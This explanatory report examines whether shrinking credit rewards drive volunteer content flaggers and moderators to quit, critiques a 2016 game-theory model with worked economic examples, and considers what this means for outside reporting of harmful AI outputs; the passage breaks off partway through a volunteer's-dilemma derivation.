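# Do shrinking credit rewards make volunteer moderators quit, and what does that mean for crowd flagging of harmful AI outputs?

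## How volunteer flagging works and what counts as dropout

Volunteer flagging lets a website's users help police it. A user who finds a post, comment or video that is harmful or breaks the rules sends the site a report, called a flag, and someone with the power to remove the content reviews it. Sites adopted flagging because their users publish more than a few moderators can read. In 2011, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 2,500 questions and 7,500 answers a day, and the company admitted in *Improved Flagging* (2011) that even its most enthusiastic moderators could not keep up.

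Finding and reporting bad content takes time and is often unpleasant, so some sites reward volunteers with points, ranks or similar tokens. The short paper *On Credit-based Incentive Mechanisms of Voluntary User Comment Reviewing in Social Networks* (Ji, 2016) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to argue that such tokens lose value as they accumulate, and that every rational volunteer must therefore eventually stop. Developers of AI systems now ask outsiders to report harmful outputs, and if Ji is right, they could lose those outsiders in the same way. Whether the argument applies to AI flagging depends largely on who the volunteers are and what they get for their work.

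### The path of one flag

Suppose a user reads a comment advertising a fake investment. Reading it has already taken time and been unpleasant. She can move on, or she can press the report button, choose a category such as spam or hate speech, and perhaps add a short explanation. Software often flags content too. On the support forum that the forum-software company Discourse runs for its customers, users flagged 2,216 items in 2025 and automated tools flagged another 1,648 (Discourse, 2026).

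The flag then joins a queue. On Reddit, a site made up of topic-based communities, this is the "modqueue", which *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) describes as a central list of reported content from which each community's volunteer moderators pick items to review. On some other sites employees review the flags, such as trained staff at YouTube and administrators on the Chinese social sites that Ji had in mind. Some sites act before anyone reviews the flags. Discourse's software hides a post once it gets enough flags and messages all moderators if a flag has waited 48 hours, according to the company's guide *Flagging a post for moderator attention*.

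Whoever reviews a flag judges both the content and the flag itself. Stack Internal's *What are flags* explains that moderators on Stack Internal, a version of the Stack Overflow software for companies, mark each flag "helpful" or "declined". A declined flag is not necessarily a mistake. Stack Overflow's *Declined flags* mentions cases in which the author had already fixed the post or the moderator missed the problem. A site that rewards only valid flags therefore makes a volunteer's rewards depend on someone else's judgment. YouTube (2016) put the accuracy of its "Trusted Flaggers", chosen for their good record, at over 90%, three times that of the average flagger. On those figures, an average user on such a site would earn points for about three flags in ten.

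In the last step, the platform responds to the volunteer, if it responds at all. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) found in *Cleaning Up the Streets* that YouTube thanked flaggers briefly and told them nothing more about the outcome, while Facebook typically promised to notify them of its decision and kept a page where they could follow their past flags. Sites with a reward scheme award points at this stage.

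### Three jobs that are easy to confuse

Casual flaggers are ordinary users who report bad content when they happen to see it. They have no duties and no say in the outcome. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 such flaggers, most of them from marginalized groups. Many saw flagging as a joint effort to keep online spaces clean.

Rating and writing notes are more deliberate than flagging. In Community Notes, a program on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A rater takes part in the decision, usually along with many others. Stack Overflow makes a similar distinction between reporting and judging. In its *A Theory of Moderation* (2009), a user needs 15 points of reputation to flag a post but 500 to review newcomers' posts.

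A standing community moderator has something closer to an official position. Reddit's moderators write their community's rules, ban users and settle disputes, as well as working through the queue. For *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) obtained private logs from 126 Reddit communities and counted 64 types of action, many of them invisible to ordinary users. Bots performed 73% of the logged actions. The division of labor between moderators and software is still changing. In *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, Horne (2026) describes an optional tool that uses language models to judge posts against a community's rules. Moderators choose whether it may remove posts or only flag them. AI has also added to moderators' work. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), a moderator of Reddit's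 AskHistorians community, writes that the team once judged only whether an answer showed expertise and must now also judge whether a person wrote it.

This report uses "reviewer" for all of these volunteers where the difference between them does not matter, but it often does. Ji's model describes a casual flagger who decides for each comment whether reporting it is worth the effort. Few people will notice if she stops. When a moderator quits, somebody must take over her queue and her set of rules, and she was probably never working for points per flag.

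The best-known estimate of how much unpaid work moderators do is for Reddit in 2020. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) used the same moderator logs, which record when each action ended. If two successive actions were no more than 60 seconds apart, they counted the gap as the time spent on the later one. They gave isolated actions that moderator's median time for the same type of action. They then extrapolated from 378 moderators in the sample to the 21,522 they counted as active across the site, and estimated that moderators did at least 466 hours of work a day in total. At $20 an hour, the median rate of American freelancers who offered similar services, this work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

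The estimate of 466 hours a day is a lower bound, since the logs leave out messages to users, discussions among moderators and the writing of bots. A different statistical method gave a range of 359 to 611 hours. Spread evenly, 466 hours would be about 78 seconds a day for each active moderator, but in the full sample the busiest tenth did 68% of the work. Losing a few of the busiest moderators could therefore hurt such a site more than losing most of the others. The estimate dates from before chatbots changed the job, but Reddit still relies on unpaid moderators. Pringle (2026) reports in *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year* that more than 100,000 communities have them, and that recruitment posts often ask for about three hours a day.

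### Rewards, and what makes one a credit

Flagging is what economists call a public good. When a flag gets a scam removed, every reader benefits, including those who never flag, and no reader's benefit reduces another's. Each user is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which is called free riding.

Sites have responded with many kinds of rewards, and YouTube's 2016 Heroes program combined several. Volunteers earned points for accurate reports, subtitles and answers in help forums, and the points moved them up through a series of levels. Level 2 gave them access to workshops, and level 3 gave them a tool for flagging many videos at once. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad And The Misunderstood Of 'YouTube Heroes'* (2016) pointed out that subtitles were by far the fastest way to collect points. Even a volunteer who cared only about points therefore had little reason to spend time on flags.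 Badges are a simpler reward. Server Fault, a sister site of Stack Overflow, lists badges for a user's first flag, 80 helpful flags and 500 helpful flags.

Privileges are a stranger reward because they often let people do more of the same work. Under Stack Overflow's 2011 rules, a user could raise ten general flags a day, plus one for every 1,000 points of reputation, up to 100 a day, so a user with 15,000 points had 25. The extra flags are valuable only to users who want to keep flagging.

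A credit is a non-cash reward, such as points, ranks or privileges, that has value only on the platform that grants it. Ji observed that sites such as Weibo and Bilibili set a maximum and usually kept each user's total confidential. Neither feature is required, so points on a public leaderboard are also credits.

Non-credit benefits are everything else a reviewer gains, including cash, satisfaction, recognition, learning, better career prospects and the removal of the harmful content itself. The categories can overlap, since a public badge is a credit that may also bring recognition. For standing moderators, non-credit benefits seem to matter more than credits. Gilbert calls the work stressful and "profoundly un-fun" and says that moderators do it because online communities matter. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Pringle that moderators would probably turn down a paid position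 because they value their independence. Reddit has a financial interest in that claim, but it is consistent with Gilbert's account.

### Marginal and average reward

Ji's argument turns on how the reward changes as a volunteer's count of valid flags grows. The marginal reward is what the next valid flag adds to her total. The average reward is the total so far divided by the number of flags. With a diminishing reward, meaning a schedule on which the marginal reward falls as the count rises, the two come apart. Here is an invented schedule:

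| Valid flag | Marginal reward (credits) | Total reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| 3rd | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| 4th | 4 | 28 | 7 |
| 5th | 2 | 30 | 6 |

Suppose the volunteer considers the effort of each flag equivalent to losing 5 credits. If credits are her only reason to flag, she should stop after the third flag, because the fourth would earn her only 4. Her decision should depend on the marginal reward, which is what the next flag would earn, rather than on her average reward, which would still be 6 credits after the fifth flag.

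Rewards can also shrink through credit inflation or a reward cap. Credit inflation is a fall in the value of every credit as the site issues more of them. A reward cap is a maximum beyond which further flags earn no credit, so the marginal reward drops to zero at once. These differ from a diminishing reward in whom they affect. Inflation reduces the value of even a newcomer's first flag. On a diminishing schedule, she starts at the highest rate, however many veterans have reached the lowest, and a cap does not affect her until she reaches it.

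### Dropout, retention and total output

Dropout means that a reviewer stops contributing permanently. A quiet month during exams is not dropout, and neither is a decline from ten flags a week to two. Researchers can't tell at first whether a reviewer has stopped permanently, so they have to choose how long a silence counts as dropout, and a short period will include people who later return. Retention is the share of reviewers who are still contributing after a stated time.

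Neither measure shows how much work gets done. Imagine a site with 1,000 reviewers who each submit 20 valid flags a year, or 20,000 in total. Half of the reviewers leave each year, regardless of experience, and 500 newcomers who work at the same rate replace them. Retention is 50% after one year and 25% after two, and only about 31 of the original reviewers remain after five, yet the site still receives 20,000 valid flags a year. If instead nobody left but everyone submitted half as many valid flags, retention would be 100% and the yearly total would fall to 10,000.

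In the first of these cases, nearly all the original reviewers eventually quit, much as Ji predicts, but the system works as well as before as long as new reviewers keep joining. Their departure would not show that shrinking credits were to blame, since people also leave because they change jobs, lose interest or fall out with a moderator. Testing the argument requires evidence on why reviewers stop, or at least a comparison between reviewers whose rewards shrank and similar ones whose rewards did not.

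Volunteers whose output is steady can still flag too little. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan cite an earlier finding that Reddit's moderators removed only about one in ten comments that showed antisocial behavior. If the volume of bad content grows, a site needs more valid flags to catch the same share of it.

### How outsiders flag AI outputs

People outside an AI company can report harmful outputs to it in three main ways. The most familiar is a report button or form in the product, such as OpenAI's form for reporting content. People who use it are like casual flaggers on a social network, except that a chatbot's answer usually appears to only one user, so if that user doesn't report it, there may be nobody else to do so.

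Another way to find harmful outputs is an organized search. In crowdsourced red-teaming, a company or an independent group invites many outsiders to look for harmful behavior, sometimes at a single event. A bounty program runs for longer and pays cash for each accepted report of a flaw. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, two companies that run such programs for software makers. Ji's conclusion covers only credits that users cannot turn into money, so it doesn't apply to bounties, though a cash reward may still be too small for the work.

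Finally, an outsider can write a flaw report, a structured account of the faulty behavior, and send it to a shared channel such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports about any company's system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so people can report a flaw before it harms anyone. Writing a report takes far more work than pressing a button. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems before building their own, and the forms they found had between 7 and 53 fields.

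## The model that predicts every rational reviewer will quit

Ji's model describes one decision by an honest user who comes across a comment that may be malicious. She can read it and do nothing more, read it and flag it if it breaks the rules, or discard it unread. Each choice has a utility, which is what she gains, physically or mentally, minus what she loses. A rational user picks the choice with the highest utility. Six quantities are enough to compare the choices. The table's last column gives invented values for a worked example, in arbitrary units of effort.

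| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c_r | Effort of reading a comment | 1 |
| p | Probability that the comment is malicious | 0.1 |
| c_p | Mental cost of reading a malicious comment | 2 |
| c_w | Effort of writing and sending a flag | 3 |
| r | Credits for a valid flag | 10 |
| u | Value of one credit to the reviewer | unknown |

Discarding the comment costs nothing and gains nothing, so its utility is 0. Reading without flagging costs c_r every time, and c_p as well whenever the comment turns out to be malicious:

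U(read only) = −c_r − p × c_p

In the example this is −1.2. A user who reads and flags has the same costs, but when the comment is malicious she also spends c_w on the flag and receives r credits worth u each:

U(read and flag) = −c_r + p × (r × u − c_p − c_w)

Reading without flagging has costs and no gains, so it is always worse than discarding, and Ji rules it out. Reading and flagging beats discarding if its utility is above 0, which happens when

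u > c_r / (p × r) + (c_p + c_w) / r

With the example values, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5, so a credit must be worth more than 1.5 units of effort.

The condition is easier to understand as effort per flag. One comment in ten is malicious, so the reviewer reads ten on average to find one, which takes 10 units of effort. The malicious comment adds 2 for unpleasantness and 3 for writing. Ten credits must therefore make up for 15 units of effort, two-thirds of it spent searching. On a cleaner site, where one comment in a hundred is malicious, she would read a hundred for each flag, and u would have to exceed 10.5. Ji accepts this and says that such a clean site doesn't need a reward scheme until malicious users turn up.

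Ji also assumes that every honest flag earns its credits. If moderators declined half of those flags, the average flag would earn 5 credits instead of 10, and the required u would double to 3.

### People who would read the comments anyway

Ji treats reading purely as a cost, which is odd for sites whose users come to read. Suppose that reading a comment is worth v to the user, because it might be funny or useful. If v is more than 1.2 in the example, she reads whether or not she intends to flag anything. The effort of reading and the unpleasantness of the occasional scam are then the same in both cases, and they cancel out when she compares them:

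U(read and flag) − U(read only) = p × (r × u − c_w)

Flagging is worthwhile whenever r × u exceeds c_w, so u only has to be above 0.3. The probability p no longer affects whether a flag is worth sending, only how often she finds something to flag. For a user who gets less out of reading, the threshold lies in between. At v = 0.5, for example, it is 1.0.

The order of events leads to the same result even if reading has no value. A user who has already read a scam can't get back the effort of reading it, so she only has to decide whether the credits are worth 3 more units of effort. Ji's threshold of 1.5 applies to volunteers deciding whether to start reading to find violations, such as those who work through a queue or probe an AI system for flaws that become rarer as the developer fixes them. Casual flaggers, who report what they happen to see, need far less encouragement.

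For reviewers who do search, a rise in p, the share of malicious comments, works against Ji's conclusion because each flag then takes less searching. Ji expects comment sections to get worse in this way as honest users quit and malicious ones stay. A reviewer whose credits are worth 1.1 would stop when a tenth of the comments are malicious, since she needs 1.5. She would start again by the time a fifth are, since she then needs only 1.0, so she would have paused rather than dropped out. Even if every comment were malicious, though, u would still have to exceed 0.6.

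### Why the rewards might run out

In the model so far, a reviewer who finds flagging worthwhile today will still find it worthwhile next year unless one of the six quantities changes. Ji's prediction that every rational reviewer will quit depends on the further claim that credit inflation, reward caps or diminishing rewards must lower u.

Ji argues that u, the value of a credit, is proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of credits the site has distributed. N grows faster on sites that give new users credits when they register. Suppose a credit is worth 3 when the site has distributed 100,000 of them. At 200,000 it is worth 1.5, and reviewers who read only to find violations stop. At a million it is worth 0.3, and those who read anyway stop flagging too.

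For u to fall this way, the total value of all credits must be fixed, so that each new credit slightly reduces the value of existing ones. Ji does not show that it is fixed, and the features the paper lists for these sites suggest otherwise. Users can't trade credits, usually can't see each other's totals, and don't compete with one another. If 500 credits unlock a feature, they unlock it however many credits other users have. Users also spend credits, which should take them out of circulation, but N includes every credit the site has ever distributed. Inflation is more plausible for a public rank, which no longer distinguishes users once everyone has it.

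Credits can nevertheless become too plentiful. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, studied scrip, an artificial currency that members of a group earn by doing services for each other and spend when they need a service themselves. Their example is the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, where parents paid each other in coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. When coupons were scarce, couples stayed at home to save them, which left nobody to earn them from. The co-op issued more, which worked well until most couples felt rich and no longer wanted to babysit. In the paper's mathematical model, each member volunteers only while she has less than a certain amount of scrip. Adding scrip helps up to a critical average amount per person. Just beyond that amount, the system crashes and nobody who works for scrip volunteers.

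This supports Ji's general worry, but not the formula. In the scrip model, a crash depends on the average amount of scrip per person, so a large group that doubles both its membership and its scrip is no closer to one. The crash also depends on fixed prices. Kash and colleagues would expect inflation to prevent it if prices could rise with the supply of scrip, because members who had felt rich would need to earn again. They recommend letting newcomers join with no scrip and adjusting the price of the service as the group grows. Flagging sites could easily copy the first recommendation. The second is riskier for them because their credits buy features from the platform rather than flags from other users. Charging more for features would help if reviewers had stopped because they already had all the credits they wanted, but it would backfire if they had stopped because each credit bought too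 little.

Ji is right that reaching a reward cap removes the incentive for anyone who flags only for credits, at least if the cap applies to the total credits she has ever earned. If it applies to her current balance, she can spend some credits and start earning again.

Sites can also move their caps. Google's Local Guides program awards points for contributions to Google Maps, including one point for each item a user reports as incorrect. Its top level was once level 5, which took 500 points. Hall wrote in *Local Guides gets updated with 5 more levels* that Google's best contributors had no motivation left once they reached it, but gave no figures on how many stopped. The top level is now level 10, at 100,000 points, according to Google's *Local Guides points, levels & badging*. A user who only reported errors would need 100,000 reports to reach it, so the cap will affect hardly any such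 users.

Ji's most general argument concerns R(n), the total reward from n valid flags. Ji says R(n) is "submodular", which here means that each additional flag adds less reward, and gives the example R(n) = α log n + β, where α and β are constants. The average reward per flag, R(n)/n, then approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed cost per flag.

The support for this premise is thin. Ji cites an earlier version of *Revenue Submodularity* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2012), a paper on auctions. It shows that in certain markets a seller's expected revenue rises by less and less as the market expands, which has no bearing on what volunteers get for flags. Ji's own model gives the same r credits for every valid flag, so total credits rise in proportion to the number of valid flags. For the premise to hold, either the site must reduce the award over time, or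 reviewers must care less about each additional credit.

Levels can produce the second effect. Local Guides earn one point for every error report, but levels 2 to 10 begin at 15, 75, 250, 500, 1,500, 5,000, 15,000, 50,000 and 100,000 points. Each threshold is two to five times the previous one, so a user's level rises roughly with the logarithm of her points, much as Ji supposes. Moving from level 4 to level 5 takes 250 error reports, while moving from level 9 to level 10 takes 50,000. A user who cared only about her level would have most reason to quit just after reaching a new one, when the next is farthest away.

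A reward can keep shrinking without ever approaching zero. Suppose the nth valid flag earns 4 + 6/n. The first earns 10, the second 7, the third 6, and each later one a little less, but always more than 4. A reviewer willing to flag for any reward above 3 would never stop. Ji concludes that whenever revenue is submodular, credits can't keep rational users contributing, but the proof covers only the logarithmic case. The general conclusion also requires the reward to eventually fall below the minimum a reviewer will accept.

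### When a rational reviewer would stop

A rational reviewer's decision depends on the marginal reward, but R(n)/n is the average. Ji uses the marginal reward for the cap, where u drops to zero while the average is still positive, but uses the average for the logarithm.

Whether a reviewer follows the marginal or the average reward makes a large difference. Suppose R(n) = 30 ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm, and each flag has a cost of 3, which is c_w for somebody who reads anyway. The formula gives nothing for the first flag, so the comparison starts with the second. The tenth flag adds 3.2 to the total and the eleventh adds 2.9, so a reviewer who follows the marginal reward stops after 10. The average reward stays above 3 until the 36th flag, so a reviewer who follows the average stops after 35.

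By then her total reward minus her total cost has fallen from 39.1 after 10 flags to 1.7 after 35, because the last 25 flags cost her 75 and brought in only 37.6. The average rule gives the point where she would break even on all her work, long after she should have stopped. Correcting Ji's rule therefore moves the predicted dropout earlier. A reviewer who had to search for violations, at a cost of 15 per flag, would not start on this schedule, because her total reward would never reach her total cost.

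Some people may still follow the average. *Do Consumers Respond to Marginal or Average Price?* (Ito, 2014) uses household electricity bills in Orange County, California, from 1999 to 2007. The border between two power companies ran through several cities, so similar households faced different prices. Prices rose in steps as households used more, and at some steps the marginal price, which is the price of the next unit, jumped by more than 80%. Households that responded to the marginal price should often have kept their use just below such a step, but Ito found no clustering there. Consumption followed the average price, and the marginal price had no significant effect after Ito controlled for the average.

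Volunteers who see only a running total of their credits could easily make the same mistake, which would keep them flagging for longer than Ji's rational user should. *Misunderstanding nonlinear prices*, which uses electricity data from British Columbia, finds a different mistake among some consumers, who take the marginal price to be the price of every unit. A reviewer who did this would misjudge what she had earned so far, but she would still stop after 10 flags because she would be comparing the reward for the next flag with its cost.

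### Adding a benefit that does not shrink

Ji's definition of utility includes mental gains as well as material ones. The model counts the distress of reading something vile but leaves out any satisfaction from getting it removed. This omission matters more than the choice between average and marginal rewards.

Let b be the non-credit benefit of each valid flag, and suppose for now that it is constant. The reviewer continues as long as the marginal reward plus b is greater than the cost. With R(n) = 30 ln n and a cost of 3, she stops after about 30 / (3 − b) flags. This is 10 flags if b is 0, as before, 15 if b is 1, 30 if b is 2 and 300 if b is 2.9. If b is 3 or more, she never stops, because b alone covers the cost and each flag still earns some credit.

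The same comparison applies after a reward cap or severe inflation. Once credits are worth nothing, b alone has to match the effort involved. That effort is 3 units for a user who reads anyway and only has to flag, but 15 for one who also has to search. Two volunteers who get equal satisfaction from removing a scam can therefore behave differently when credits lose their value, and the one who searches on purpose is more likely to quit.

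Ji's prediction that every rational reviewer will quit thus depends on b being smaller than the cost for every one of them. Ji gives no argument for this, and sets aside "irrational" users, such as those who get into fights with malicious commenters or waste time on useless comments for nothing. But a user who enjoys the fight, or is glad to protect other readers, is rational under Ji's own definition of utility and just has a larger b.

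Kash and colleagues include such people in their model and call them altruists. In Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, the top 1% of sharing computers provided nearly half of all responses. After a crash, altruists keep a scrip system running on a limited scale. They can also cause the crash, since members who can count on free help have less reason to earn scrip. In one example, each member can meet 1% of requests and the helper loses a tenth of what the recipient gains. Slightly more than 1,145 altruists are then enough to make everybody else stop volunteering. A few devoted reviewers may therefore keep a site running, but most of its users could still quit, as the model predicts.

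A constant b is also an assumption. *People Are Slow to Adapt to the Warm Glow of Giving* offers some support for it in two experiments with 615 people. In one, participants spent $5 a day for five days, either on themselves or on another person. Happiness declined significantly among those who spent the money on themselves, but not among the givers. In the other, participants won small sums over ten rounds, and happiness declined about half as fast among those who won for a charity as among those who won for themselves. But the first experiment lasted only five days, and giving money is more pleasant than reviewing hate speech.

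If b shrinks, even slowly, the model again predicts that the reviewer will quit. Suppose b starts at 4, above the cost of 3, and falls by 1% with each flag. She then stops after 51 flags on the same logarithmic schedule. Costs can also change. Practice might make flags quicker to write, which would keep her going longer, but repeated exposure to abuse might make each new case harder to bear.

Ji has almost no data to settle any of this. He or she mentions that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had closed its reward system years earlier, and cites a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu for the claim that Bilibili's had achieved far less than expected. The paper doesn't include the number of reviewers in either system or any record of when they stopped. A company may close a reward system because it costs too much or attracts false reports, and a disappointing one may never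 have had many volunteers.

### What to look for in a site's records

Sites that log flags could better distinguish Ji's three reasons, because each should leave a different pattern in the logs. A reward cap should produce a cluster of departures just after reviewers reach it, and the cluster should move if the site moves the cap. With diminishing rewards, a reviewer's risk of quitting should rise with her own count of valid flags, regardless of the date or how many credits others have. As the total number of credits grows, inflation should reduce flagging by all users, including newcomers, at about the same time.

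A rival explanation has nothing to do with credits. Many people try flagging once or twice, find that it doesn't suit them and leave. Those who remain like it, or at least don't mind it. Records would then show that the risk of quitting starts high and falls with experience.

A falling risk of quitting may not refute Ji, because a group's overall rate can fall even when no individual's risk does. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, illustrated this with former prisoners who return to crime and former smokers who return to smoking. Their relapse rates decline with time, but there may be two groups, each with a constant risk. As the high-risk people relapse, the low-risk people make up more and more of those who remain. In their numerical example, 80% of the population at the start has a constant rate of 0.06 per unit of time, and 20% has a constant rate of 0.01. The overall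 rate starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01.

The overall rate can fall even while everyone's own rate is rising. Lesniewski (2026), in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, gives a compact formula for this, which he applies to homeowners who pay off their mortgages early:

change in the overall rate = average change in individual rates − variance of individual rates

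The variance measures how much people's rates differ. It appears in the formula because people with the highest rates leave fastest, which lowers the average among those who stay. In Vaupel and Yashin's example, the variance at the start is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05², or 0.0004. If everybody's rate rose by 0.0002 per unit of time, the overall rate would still fall at first, by 0.0002 per unit of time.

The next table applies these numbers to an imaginary site, with time in weeks. Casual reviewers start with a 6% weekly risk of quitting and committed ones with 1%, and both risks rise by 0.02 percentage points a week.

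| Week | Risk for casual reviewers | Risk for committed reviewers | Casual share of those remaining | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 6.5% | 1.5% | 53% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 7.0% | 2.0% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 75 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 9% | 2.9% |

An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that reviewers become less likely to quit with experience, even though each of them is becoming more likely to. The overall risk starts to rise only after about week 75, when few casual reviewers are left. Pooling can hide much steeper increases too. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) combined a group whose failure rate rose exponentially with a second group whose rate was constant and much lower. The second group made up only 5% of the total, but the overall rate began to fall almost immediately.

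Ji's mechanism can produce a falling quit rate even without ill-matched newcomers. Suppose all reviewers face the 30 ln n schedule and gain nothing else from flagging, but the effort each flag takes them, measured in the same units as the reward, is spread evenly between 0 and 30. Reviewers with high effort stop after one or two flags, those with an effort of 3 stop after 10, and those with an effort of 0.3 stop after 100. Roughly one reviewer in n is still active after n flags. The chance that the next flag is a reviewer's last is then about 10% after ten flags and about 1% after a hundred, even though every reviewer quits because her reward has shrunk.

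We therefore can't tell from the shape of the overall curve whether Ji or the rival explanation is right. A better test is to compare reviewers with similar early behavior, which removes some of the differences between them, or to look at what happens when a site changes its rewards. A more generous schedule should keep similar reviewers for longer if shrinking credits drive people away, but should make little difference if most of those who leave were never suited to the work.

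| Explanation | Who stops, and when | Expected effect of changing the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward cap | Reviewers who have just reached the maximum | Raising the cap moves the cluster of departures to the new maximum |
| Diminishing reward | Each reviewer becomes more likely to stop as her own count of valid flags rises, though the overall risk may fall | A schedule that declines more slowly delays departures |
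| Credit inflation | Flagging declines among newcomers and veterans alike as the site issues more credits | Issuing fewer credits slows the decline |
| Ill-matched reviewers leave early | Many newcomers stop after a few flags, and a core stays | Little change in who leaves |

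## What public-goods economics adds to the model

Ji's reviewer decides as if she were the only reader. Other users affect her in the model only by receiving credits, which dilutes hers. On a real site, somebody else might report the same scam, so she may be tempted to free ride. Public-goods theory covers this temptation and why many people resist it.

### Why each user leaves it to the others

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that large groups supply too little of any good that all their members share, because each member bears the full cost of her contribution but gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose that removing a scam is worth 0.5 units of effort to each of 100 readers, and that flagging it takes 3 units. A flag would give the group a net gain of 47 units, but the reader who sent it would spend 3 units to gain 0.5, so she doesn't flag the scam.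 This is true even if reading the scam takes no effort and doesn't upset her, so a site that perfectly protected its reviewers from disturbing content would still receive too few flags.

The standard model of free riding comes from a 1986 paper by Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian. As Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, each person divides her resources between herself and the public good, taking others' contributions as given. For flagging, the main resource is time. Let x be the free time a user keeps for herself, g the time she spends flagging, and G the total time all users spend flagging. Her utility is u(x, G), so she cares how much flagging gets done but not who does it.

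Suppose each of n users has 10 free hours a week and utility u = ln x + ln G, where x is the hours she keeps for herself and G is the total hours all users spend flagging. Each user flags until another minute of flagging is worth as much to her as another minute of free time. That happens when x = G, so each user flags for g = 10/(n + 1) hours. They would all be better off if everyone flagged for 5 hours.

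| Users | Hours each user flags | Total hours | Total if everyone flagged for 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 500 |

In the example, a hundred users do barely more flagging in total than ten. Outside help hardly raises the total either. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among BBV's surprising results that a lump-sum tax on contributors, spent on the public good, reduces their voluntary contributions by the full amount of the tax. Free flagging software has nearly the same effect in the example. If it does the equivalent of 5 hours of flagging a week, the hundred users cut their own total from 9.9 hours to just under 5.

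In the model, very few people do most of the work when resources differ. Faias and colleagues cite a proof by the economist James Andreoni that in a large group only the richest person contributes. Here, free time takes the place of wealth. If one of the hundred users has 40 free hours instead of 10, she spends 20 hours flagging and the other 99 users spend none. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, consider such conclusions absurd for charity, since most households give something. They are less absurd for online moderation, where the busiest tenth of Reddit's moderators did 68% of the work, though the other nine-tenths still did some.

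Free riding supports Ji's premise that a site can't count on enough flags from rational users who get no reward. But it doesn't explain why flagging would decline over time, because the shortage exists from the first day. The public-goods model also contradicts Ji's prediction that comment sections will deteriorate as honest users quit. In the model, each departure makes flagging scarcer and gives the remaining users more reason to flag. If 50 of the 100 users with 10 free hours quit, the others would flag for 12 minutes a week instead of 6, and the total would fall by only about 1%.

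### Warm glow

Most people contribute more than this model predicts. Andreoni's explanation, which he published in 1989 and 1990, is that they also get something from the act of contributing. He called this benefit warm glow. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* sets out three utility functions:

- pure altruist: u(x, G)
- pure egoist: u(x, g)
- impure altruist: u(x, G, g)

The impure altruist wants the scam removed and also likes being the one who got it removed, so somebody else's flag is not a perfect substitute for her own. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) make the same point about donations in *Why Do People Give?*. Andreoni and Payne admit that this warm glow is something of a black box. It may include sympathy, guilt, obedience to a norm or a wish for approval.

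Even a weak warm glow makes a large difference in a large group. Adding 0.1 × ln g to the example's utility function gives a user's own flagging a tenth of the weight of total flagging. Each of the hundred users then flags for about an hour a week instead of 6 minutes. With a thousand users, each flags for 55 minutes, compared with 36 seconds for pure altruists. The 5 hours of free flagging by software reduces the hundred users' total by less than half an hour. The logarithm exaggerates the effect of warm glow in one respect, because it makes everybody flag at least a little.

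Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain why group size matters so much. They split a person's own motivation into two parts:

own motivation = joy of giving + w / n^κ

Here w is how much the reviewer cares about the public good, n is the size of the group, and κ measures how much the effect of one contribution shrinks as the group grows. If κ is above zero, the second part almost disappears in a large group. So on a big site, the non-credit benefit b, which decides whether a reviewer continues once her credits are worthless, must be mainly warm glow.

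The experiments that Andreoni and Payne review suggest that warm glow exists. Crumpler and Grossman found that 57% of participants gave to a charity even though every dollar they gave reduced the experimenter's own donation by a dollar, so the charity gained nothing. Some may have given because they thought the experimenter expected it, but a wish for approval is itself one of the motives in the black box. Tonin and Vlassopoulos got a similar result with work instead of money. A charity would receive £15 whatever participants did, but the harder they worked, the more of the £15 counted as their own gift. They worked significantly harder than without this arrangement.

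Warm glow also depends on what the gift achieves. Andreoni and Payne cite work by Konow in which giving to needier or more deserving recipients produced warmer feelings. If the same holds for flagging, reporting a threat should be more satisfying than reporting the same spammer for the fiftieth time. A reviewer who never learns what came of her flags may lose some of that satisfaction.

### When one flag is enough

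Hours of flagging are a poor measure of what a single harmful comment requires, because one valid flag may get it removed, and further flags then add nothing. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game in which one volunteer can provide a good for the whole group, and everybody loses if nobody does. Each witness's best choice depends on what the others do, so a witness should flag the comment if nobody else will and leave it if somebody will.

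Let h be the benefit to each witness if anyone flags, and let c be the cost to each person who does, with h greater than c. There are n witnesses, who can't see each other's flags, and each flags with probability q. A witness who flags gets h − c. If she doesn't, she gets h unless the other n − 1 all stay silent too, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(n−1). In equilibrium both choices must be equally good for her, because otherwise every witness would make the same choice. This means that

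c = h × (1 − q)^(n−1)

and therefore

q = 1 − (c/h)^(1/(n−1))

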